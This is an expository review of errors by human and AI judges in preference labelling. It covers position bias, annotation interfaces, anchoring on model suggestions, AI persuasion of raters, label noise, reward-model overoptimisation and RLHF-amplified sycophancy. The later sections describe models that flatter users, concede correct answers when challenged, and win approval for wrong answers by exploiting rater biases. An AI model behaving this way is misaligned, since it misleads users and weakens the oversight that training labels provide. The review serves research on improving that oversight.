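Annotators in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they had read most recently, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, since the researchers did not make sure that the two positions were balanced. The second response also scored higher for helpfulness in 39.3% of pairs, and the first in 33.9%. Either explanation fits these scores too, because annotators could see both responses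 when they scored them.

Swapping the order of the responses is a better test of position bias. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons in reverse order, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. People also showed no overall preference for either position.

Both results are consistent with a small position effect. Suppose annotators judge 95 of every 100 pairs on merit but always choose the second response in the other five. If the better response is equally likely to be in either position, annotators will choose the second response five percentage points more often than the first, close to the gap that Wang and colleagues found. Reversing the order would change only those five choices, leaving 95% the same. A position effect in human preference labels is possible but probably small, and a developer can keep it from favouring one model by randomising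 the order.

A swap test, which shows people the same pair again in reverse order, can't distinguish a position effect from ordinary inconsistency, because people may change their answer for either reason. To separate them, a developer could repeat some pairs in the original order and others in reverse. If annotators make the same choice on 80% of the pairs repeated in the original order but only 75% of those reversed, position probably accounts for the five-point difference.

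### One claim at a time

Long responses are hard to compare because people have to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested a screen that breaks responses into short claims:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. For example, a sentence about someone who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them.
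2. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
3. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword on each line.
4. The annotator reads the claims, the original responses or both, and then chooses a response as usual.

The researchers recruited 160 crowdworkers, who each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain screen that showed the two full responses. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain screen, and DxHF took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average. The 4.7-point improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.03). It rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their answers.

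"Accuracy" here means matching the choice recorded in Anthropic's early dataset, whose annotators had largely followed their own intuitions. A participant who noticed a mistake the original annotator had missed could lose a point. The study used only ten conversations, and Shi and colleagues had excluded short responses, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The statistical test allows for differences between people but not between conversations, so another ten conversations might give a noticeably different result.

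In a smaller study, 36 people used DxHF with and without two of its features. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from only 108 comparisons, too few to tell whether either feature helped.

Some participants found the plain screen easier for simple questions. Another warned that someone who looks only at separate claims may miss the overall impression of a response. Shi and colleagues agree that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. They also acknowledge that it could introduce its own bias, because a language model determines what to emphasise.

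### Many items at once

Annotators can also give more feedback per decision by comparing several items at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a screen that arranges video clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user selects two groups of clips, watches them side by side and says which group is better. The program turns the answer into several pairwise preferences. If one group has five clips and the other has eight, it creates eight pairs, so every clip appears at least once.

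Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this screen and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a one-legged robot to move forward, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. The robot's average reward was 1043 after training with groups and 648 after training with pairs, and groups did better in seven of ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. If the two screens were equally good, the grouped screen would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

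The researchers had given the robot a known goal, so they could check people's preferences against the correct answers. The group screen produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, apparently with no loss of accuracy (10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs), but participants found it more mentally demanding.

Simulations suggest that the choice of what to compare matters, as does the number of preferences. When simulated users gave the same number of preferences with every method, comparing groups picked by the program worked worse than comparing pairs. Groups picked by the user worked best, though their advantage over pairs was not significant. The simulated users had an advantage in picking groups because they used the clips' true rewards, which a real person could only estimate.

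This screen would be hard to adapt to chatbots because people can watch several robot clips at once but can't take in eight essays at a glance. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to language models, and they recommend fewer than 200 clips per round.

A simpler approach is to have annotators rank a short list. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes how annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent, because misreading one of nine responses can affect all eight comparisons that include it. OpenAI kept all the comparisons for a prompt together during training, which reduced the risk of the reward model overfitting to them.

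Screens can also show too many possible labels. In *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023) had crowdworkers identify concerns in passages from anti-vaccination websites, choosing from 19 specific concerns under five headings, such as "Health risks". They compared six ways of presenting the concerns, spending the same amount on each, and used the F1 score to measure accuracy against labels that three of the researchers had agreed on after discussion. Those three had initially disagreed about 45% of the passages.

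In two of the versions, each worker saw only a few of the concerns. Workers scored 0.50 when the concerns on their screen belonged together and 0.34 when the researchers had grouped them at random. Seeing "poor quality" research next to "lacking quantity" may have helped workers tell the two concerns apart. Workers with a short list also ticked more boxes in total, about 1.5 per passage compared with 0.9 for those who saw the full list. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that workers may want to tick something on every screen.

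If so, it helps to give people passages with something to tick. In another version, one worker first chose the relevant headings, and other workers saw only the specific concerns under those headings. This raised the share of boxes that should be ticked from 3% to 13%. The F1 score for the specific concerns rose from 0.50 to 0.57, mainly because workers ticked fewer wrong boxes.

For workers who saw the full list, adding headings made little difference on easy labels but raised the F1 score by 0.40 on the hardest ones. This result is shaky because only seven people used the list with headings and ten used it without them. The differences among all six versions also shrank when the researchers took a majority vote of three workers. A better screen therefore matters most to a developer who collects only one label per item or wants to keep individual judgements.

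### When everyone takes the same shortcut

A screen that leads everyone to make the same mistake can increase agreement while making the labels worse. Suppose the longer response is better in 70 of 100 pairs. Annotators who read both responses carefully choose the better one 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree on 68% of the pairs, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. If the screen leads all five to choose the longer response, they agree on every pair, but their majority vote is right only 70% of the time.

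The developer then adds a word count above each response, and the annotators all start choosing the longer one. They now agree on every pair and finish much sooner, but they are right only 70% of the time, and a majority vote doesn't help. A developer who measured only agreement and speed would conclude that the new screen was better.

Discarding disagreement can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, agreement was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs where even these differed widely, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose answers averaged about zero. Cleaning the data this way may well help a reward model, but the higher figure doesn't show that the remaining labels are right, because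 the three most similar of five answers would agree perfectly even if people chose by tossing coins.

Test-retest agreement won't reveal a shared shortcut either, since it misses any stable bias. Reiter and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in AI judges. They had seven language models label Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the instructions, three times each. The versions differed in whether the model judged both questions together, whether it labelled tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it stated its confidence. A model's median kappa was 0.91 when it repeated the task with the same instructions and 0.76 between different versions.

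The share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful varied more across versions of the task for models than for people, with standard deviations of 5.60 to 5.72 percentage points for models and 2.70 to 3.31 for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some versions asked the models to state their confidence and none asked people to. Across the six versions that didn't ask the models either, their standard deviations were 4.63 and 5.13 points, still 1.4 and 1.9 times as high as for people. Asking about offensive and hateful language together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about six points but raised the models' share by almost three. A developer who has tested a task on people therefore still needs to test it on an AI judge.

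A developer can look for shortcuts by randomly assigning annotators to different screens and having them judge the same items, as Kern and colleagues did. If the labels differ by more than chance would explain, at least one screen is influencing them. The comparison doesn't show which screen is better, and it misses shortcuts that people take on every screen.

A second test uses pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the example with word counts, the developer could select pairs where experts have confirmed that the shorter response is better. Annotators who read carefully would still be right about 80% of the time, while those who always choose the longer response would be wrong every time. The developer has to suspect a particular shortcut to design this test, but doesn't need to know the right answers for the rest of the dataset.

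The same method could show whether DxHF's shading makes people overlook errors. Researchers could add a factual error to one response in each pair and randomly show the false claim in dark text to some annotators and in light grey to others. If annotators miss the error more often when it is grey, then many of them will overlook the same claim whenever the model wrongly shades a relevant one grey. Shi and colleagues measured only how often people matched earlier choices, so they did not test the prediction that such a screen creates shared mistakes.

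## How seeing the model's answer affects the judge

DxHF leaves the verdict to the annotator, but in other tools a model fills in a label first, and the annotator accepts or changes it. If the model is usually right, this should prevent many careless mistakes. But an annotator who would have chosen the right label without the suggestion may accept a wrong one because it is already there.

Over-trust means relying on a model's output more than its accuracy warrants. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Despite its name, over-trust is a behavior, whereas trust is the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably." They measure reliance by counting how often people accept a model's answers, especially wrong ones.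 The two can differ, since someone who thinks little of a model may still accept its answers to avoid checking them.

### Fixing a model's mistakes

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that people trusted a model less when they gave it feedback. The researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around the faces that a program had supposedly detected. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Everyone said whether the boxes in each photograph were correct. About half the participants also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds.

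For some participants the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. Whichever pattern they saw, people who fixed mistakes rated the program less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't. The researchers had expected trust to rise when the program seemed to respond to corrections. They suspect fixing a mistake makes the mistake more memorable, because fixing it takes longer than agreeing with a correct answer.

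However, the people who fixed mistakes also believed that the program was learning from them, and either the fixing or the belief could have lowered their trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two by adding a group that fixed mistakes without expecting the program to learn and a group that expected it to learn without fixing anything. The belief made no difference. Fixing mistakes led people to say that the program had changed for the worse. The abstract also reports effects on trust and estimated accuracy, but neither was statistically significant. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this evidence is only partly new.

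In two further experiments, 144 crowdworkers and 94 students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some of them also corrected its list of the five words that mattered most in each passage, but doing so didn't affect their trust. Whether or not they made corrections, participants tended to think the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. People in the face experiment had thought a program with constant accuracy was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion and feels less like correcting errors. That could explain the different results, but the experiments also varied in material, length and type of program.

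All these experiments measured attitudes. The researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the program's correct answers or its mistakes, so the remaining participants can't have accepted many wrong answers. The 2020 result therefore shows that people who correct a model don't always come to overrate it. People who test their own models too narrowly may overrate them, because they rarely see them fail. But neither result shows whether annotators will notice a model's mistakes.

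### Less trust, more agreement

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) measured both attitudes and choices. They asked 36 people to judge from census profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A model used active learning to pick the profiles and learned from the answers. Each person answered 20 questions from a model that had barely begun to learn and 20 from one that had almost finished. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the model's predictions, and the third saw the profiles, the predictions and a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced each prediction.

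| What people saw | Agreed with early model | Agreed with late model | Correct with early model | Correct with late model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

The first row shows how often people agreed with predictions they couldn't see. Agreement was higher in the groups that saw more, but accuracy didn't follow the same pattern. With 12 people in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The clearest result is that explanations improved the labels of people who had done well in a practice round, but made those who had done badly more likely to agree with wrong predictions. The models ended up about equally accurate whichever group had taught them.

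Of all the groups, people who saw explanations reported the least trust in the early model. Their average rating was 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the late model. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people judge how far the model had progressed. Yet the same group agreed with the early model most often. The explanations seem to have made people more realistic about the model in general without making them more likely to reject its individual mistakes.

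Earlier work by Rosenthal and Dey was more favourable to showing predictions. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) reports two studies of what information a program should give people when asking them for a label. According to Amershi and colleagues, people in the first study sorted strangers' emails and judged whether strangers could be interrupted, while people in the second labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both, people labelled most accurately when the program showed them enough context and its prediction, but not its uncertainty.

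The two sets of results are compatible. People who label their own activity usually know what they were doing and can easily reject a wrong prediction when they have context to remind them, but few people know a stranger's income. The active learner also selected the profiles with the most uncertain predictions, so those predictions were probably little better than guesses. Rosenthal and Dey used a questionnaire rather than a live learner, as Ghai and colleagues point out, so their participants didn't face questions that became harder as the model improved.

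### When a suggestion helps and when it anchors

Whether suggestions improve labels depends on how often the model is right and what people do with its answers. Suppose there are two possible labels, and let $m$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong suggestions that people catch, and $f$ the share of its correct suggestions that they wrongly change. The accuracy of the final labels is then

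$$m(1-f) + (1-m)c$$

Suppose an annotator working without help is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right about the same item. We first assume that the annotator never changes a correct suggestion, so $f$ is zero.

| Model's accuracy | Annotator catches 30% of its mistakes | Annotator catches 80% of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 92% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

Suggestions make the labels worse only in the top left case. With a catch rate of 30%, the model has to be right at least 71% of the time for its suggestions to improve the labels.

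In the bottom left case, accuracy rises from 80% to 93% even though the annotator is badly anchored. Alone, the annotator would have correctly labelled eight of the ten items the model got wrong, but after seeing the model's suggestions labels only three of them correctly. Accuracy still rises because the suggestions prevent 18 mistakes the annotator would have made on items the model got right. The seven remaining errors are all mistakes the model made, whereas the annotator's own mistakes may have been scattered at random.

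A majority vote makes this worse. If five annotators each have an independent 30% chance of catching a mistake, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time, so the vote corrects fewer mistakes than one annotator would. Voting helps only if each annotator catches more than half of the mistakes.

Now suppose the annotator also changes one correct suggestion in ten. With a model that is right 90% of the time, final accuracy drops to 84%. This is still better than the annotator alone but worse than accepting every suggestion. To improve on the model, people have to fix more labels than they spoil:

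$$(1-m)c > mf$$

An annotator who catches 30% of the errors made by a model that is right 90% of the time can wrongly change about 3% of its correct suggestions before the labels become less accurate than the model's own. If the model is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.3%. An equally careful person therefore finds it harder to improve on a better model.

People may catch few of a model's mistakes because its answers anchor them, or because they also find those items difficult. To tell whether anchoring is responsible, a developer has to compare the catch rate with the accuracy of people who judge the same items without suggestions.

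### Checking suggested labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, modelling the errors on those a language model had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers measured accuracy on the last seven, three of which were correct.

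People caught 82% of mistakes such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that required the same knowledge to judge. If a model rarely misreads a digit but sometimes misapplies a rule, its mistakes will mostly be the kind people are worst at finding.

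People's decisions were right about two-thirds of the time, while accepting every suggestion would have been right 43% of the time. This doesn't show whether the suggestions helped, because nobody did the task without them. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the low catch rate for rule-based mistakes was due to anchoring or to a poor understanding of the rules.

Some people had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and missed more mistakes, which Beck and colleagues attribute to the extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The benefit could be greater in practice, since most of a good model's suggestions are correct and unnecessary changes do more damage. This assumes that people stay as alert when mistakes are rare.

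A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, and neither did whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. So people didn't simply form an impression of the AI at the start and stick to it. Their existing attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more mistakes and were more accurate than enthusiasts, though they also rejected more correct figures. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so scepticism may not be the cause.

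*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw labels suggested by GPT-4 with annotators who saw none. The 410 annotators labelled quotations from community discussions, mainly about vaccination in New York, using categories such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quotation, and a category counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned to the New York quotations. When annotators could see GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

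The suggestions changed which categories annotators assigned as well as how much they agreed. Annotators working alone assigned the category "Basing decisions on data" to four quotations, and those who saw suggestions listed as text assigned it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels could conclude that data mattered far more to people's decisions about vaccination than a researcher using the first.

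Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quotation) than without them (54 seconds), partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But they felt more confident with the suggestions and believed they understood the task better.

These results don't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because there is no agreed list of correct labels. With 20 categories, annotators may have overlooked some that they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out. Deliberately wrong suggestions would help distinguish useful reminders from anchoring. If annotators accept "Getting back to normal" for an unrelated quotation, they are following the suggestion rather than recognising something they had missed.

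The results show that a developer shouldn't test a model on labels it has suggested. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the labels of people working alone, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A reward model's score could rise in the same way if it supplied the suggestions for its own test set.

### Raters with an AI assistant

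*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested AI assistance for people judging a language model's output. Crowdworkers checked whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' responses were factually accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web 87.7%.

The researchers first combined the two without letting either see the other's answers:

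1. The AI checks each sentence 50 times, and its most common verdict becomes its answer.
2. The share of valid checks that gave this verdict serves as its confidence.
3. If its confidence is above 62%, its answer stands.
4. If not, the majority vote of the human raters decides.

People decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, their vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their votes raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 89.3%, because the 11-point improvement applied to so few sentences. The gain may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

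They then gave other raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
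| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. This meets the test for anchoring above, because unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict and confidence score also relied on the AI too much, even though its confidence was low on all these sentences. This fits Rosenthal and Dey's finding that information about uncertainty didn't improve labels. The grade for the anchoring evidence is "shown in language-model feedback".

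Search results and quotations were the only help that clearly improved overall accuracy. They gave raters evidence to check without a suggested conclusion. Individual accuracy reached 73.3% with this help, compared with a reported 69.3% without assistance, although the first row of the table implies a baseline closer to 67%.

In a later round, the researchers collected enough judgements from raters who were shown evidence to take a majority vote. Using these votes for the difficult sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the 89.3% came from the first round, when raters had less experience. By the final round, the individual accuracy of unassisted raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's answers gave 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences by then, and showing raters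 the AI's full analysis, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

The screen with two opposing analyses resembled a debate with one turn for each side. It kept raters from relying too much on either analysis but didn't clearly help them, although both analyses quoted evidence. Raters may have found the arguments hard to weigh and ignored both. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier studies, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. They also mention that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in AI output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

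Ordinary preference labelling includes a weak version of the same contrast. An annotator who sees two responses give different dates for a treaty knows that at least one is wrong, but has less reason to look up the date if both give the same wrong one. Annotators may therefore find it harder to notice errors that a model makes consistently than errors it makes only sometimes, though none of these experiments tested this.

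Annotators can also ask a chatbot which response is better. They then see its verdict and usually its reasons, a combination that misled the raters in Jain and colleagues' study. An annotator who submits the chatbot's choice without assessing it adds no human judgement, so the developer pays for human feedback but gets an AI label. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement will look like independent confirmation. None of these studies measured how often annotators consult chatbots.

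A developer can ask annotators for a judgement before showing them the model's suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The developer can also compare annotators' answers before and after the suggestion to measure how often a wrong one changes a correct judgement. However, people may defend their first answer even when the suggestion is right. Alternatively, the developer can leave the suggestion off a random sample of items and show a wrong one on some items with known answers. If annotators are right on 80% of these items without a suggestion and 30% with a wrong one, wrong suggestions lower their accuracy by 50 percentage points.

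### When the model argues its case

A chatbot's response often includes reasons to believe it, and a fluent argument can influence a judge more than a label alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled humans are. In their first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

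The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a fourth experiment, donations to a charity were higher after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser than after an unrelated conversation, and the increase was more than three times as large with the AI.

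The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

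Rating policy proposals is a different task from overseeing a model. A proposal has no correct rating, so someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The participants were giving their own opinions, and nobody had asked them to check claims or paid them to be right. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, and nobody argued the other side. An annotator normally has written criteria and a second response to compare, and may be able to look things up. These differences should make annotators harder to mislead, so the failure is still graded "shown only in similar tasks" for people judging language-model responses.

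Annotators could be more vulnerable, however, because they often judge subjects they know little about and have limited time for each item. In the policy experiments, the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). With limited time, annotators are also likely to leave several claims unchecked in a response that makes 37, the average number in a conversation with an unrestricted AI. A developer could limit the length of a model's arguments for its own answer, or show annotators the sources without the arguments, as in the most successful version of Jain and colleagues' assistant.

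When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for preference training, because a label records what an annotator thought just after reading the response. The label stays in the dataset even if the annotator later has doubts, and further training can produce models that win approval for wrong answers.

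## What training does with judges' errors

Mistakes in preference labels tend to largely cancel out in reward model training if annotators make the opposite mistakes about as often. Otherwise, they can end up in the reward model's scores, and training a language model on those scores can turn a slight tendency among annotators into a regular pattern in its responses.

### Random mistakes

Suppose annotators would choose response A over response B with probability $p$ if they never slipped, and each label has an independent probability $e$ of recording the opposite choice. The share of labels that favour A is then

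$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If A is truly one point better than B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives $p$ = 73.1%. With $e$ = 0.2, the estimate for people who judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, A wins 63.9% of the labels. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the fitted gap is $\ln(0.639/0.361)$, or about 0.57 points instead of one. Random slips can't reverse the order unless they flip more than half of the labels.

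Judges' errors make labels less informative. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 23 percentage points to 14, so a developer needs roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better. Large gaps between responses shrink the most, because judges choose even a terrible response by mistake in one label out of five. A response that is two points worse is scored one point worse, and one that is four points worse is scored only 1.3 points worse.

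A developer who knows $e$ can correct for the errors by solving for $p$, which here gives (0.639 − 0.2)/0.6, or 73.1% again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this correction for methods that train directly on comparisons, and suggests that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. The correction fails at an error rate of 50%, when the labels are random. It also assumes the same error rate for every pair, but people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

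Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in Anthropic's early dataset. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. (For a true gap of one point, the formula predicts halving at just under 25%.) Ranking accuracy fell much less, with 10% of the labels reversed lowering the share of correctly ranked pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

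Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu takes this to suggest that mistakes on close calls are especially harmful. But the experiment reversed all of the close pairs, so the errors weren't random. An annotator who can't decide would still get about half of them right.

At 50%, the labels contained no information, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Using this model to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking one at random. The winner's score kept rising with the number of candidates, but that happens with any scoring rule, even a meaningless one, so it is not evidence of improvement.

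Asking annotators for reasons may not expose wrong labels either. Wu showed 50 annotators responses they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and the annotators missed 91% of these swaps. Some then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Now suppose annotators make no random errors but are swayed by a confident tone. A response's score is its quality plus a bias. The two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for bias. The language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model.

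The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25}$, or 1.12, so the winning response scores about 1.97 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that such a gain divides in proportion to the variances, which are 1 and 0.25:

$$\text{quality: } 1.97 \times \frac{1}{1.25} \approx 1.58 \qquad\qquad \text{bias: } 1.97 \times \frac{0.25}{1.25} \approx 0.4$$

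An unbiased judge would have raised quality by 1.77 points. The loss from the judge's bias is modest, about the same as from choosing among 11 responses instead of 16. But the chosen responses also sound more confident than their quality justifies.

More labels would reveal the correct ranking if annotators' errors were all random, but here they only give a more precise estimate of quality plus bias. The labels don't show whether annotators preferred a response for its quality or its tone, so the developer needs other evidence, such as an expert's verdict or a test with a known answer.

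Correcting for random error can make training worse when the errors aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label reversals with reversals that depended on response length and created a preference for shorter responses. It found that one method designed to cope with noisy labels did worse than ordinary training once the length-dependent reversals reached 20%.

The result also changes if bias and quality are related. With bell curves, the average gain in quality from choosing the best of 16 is

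$$1.77 \times \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{score})}{\operatorname{SD}(\text{score})}$$

where the covariance is positive if quality and score tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Replacing quality with bias gives the gain in bias.

| Bias and quality | SD of bias | Correlation | Change in quality | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.39 |
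| Appealing responses tend to be better | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.67 | +0.67 |
| Appealing responses tend to be worse | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.53 | 0 |
| Strong bias, and appealing responses are usually worse | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.38 | +2.01 |

When the bias is weak, quality can still improve a lot, however the bias relates to quality. In the last row, however, picking the top-scoring response raises the score by 1.63 points but lowers quality, and picking from more responses lowers quality further. This could happen when a question contains a false belief and the best answer corrects it, but annotators strongly favour agreement.

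The relation can also change during training. Longer answers may be better on the whole because they are more thorough, but a model that keeps making its answers longer will eventually pad them.

Gao and colleagues observed such a turning point at OpenAI. Since human labels are expensive, they had a large reward model label 100,000 pairs of responses and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels. As they optimised responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality would always rise with the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model.

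The large model made no labelling errors, so the decline came from what the smaller models had failed to learn. Adding labels reduced this problem once there were more than about 2,000. With more labels, a developer can therefore train a reward model that imitates its judges more closely, including their biases.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them, was common in AI assistants in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found, for example, that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when a user asked "Are you sure?"

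"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human labels contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from an early Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then used these features to predict which response the annotator had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Annotators also favoured truthful responses. No single feature made more than about a six-percentage-point difference to a response's chance of being preferred.

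Even a preference of that size can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard idealisation of preference training. If the original model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, the trained model writes it with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

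where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and annotators choose agreement over correction in 55% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points. If the responses differ in nothing else, the trained model agrees 23% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 40% when it is 5 and 65% when it is 10. The labels are the same in all three cases. But if the original model agreed only once in 1,000 times, even the strongest of these settings would raise the figure to just 0.7%.

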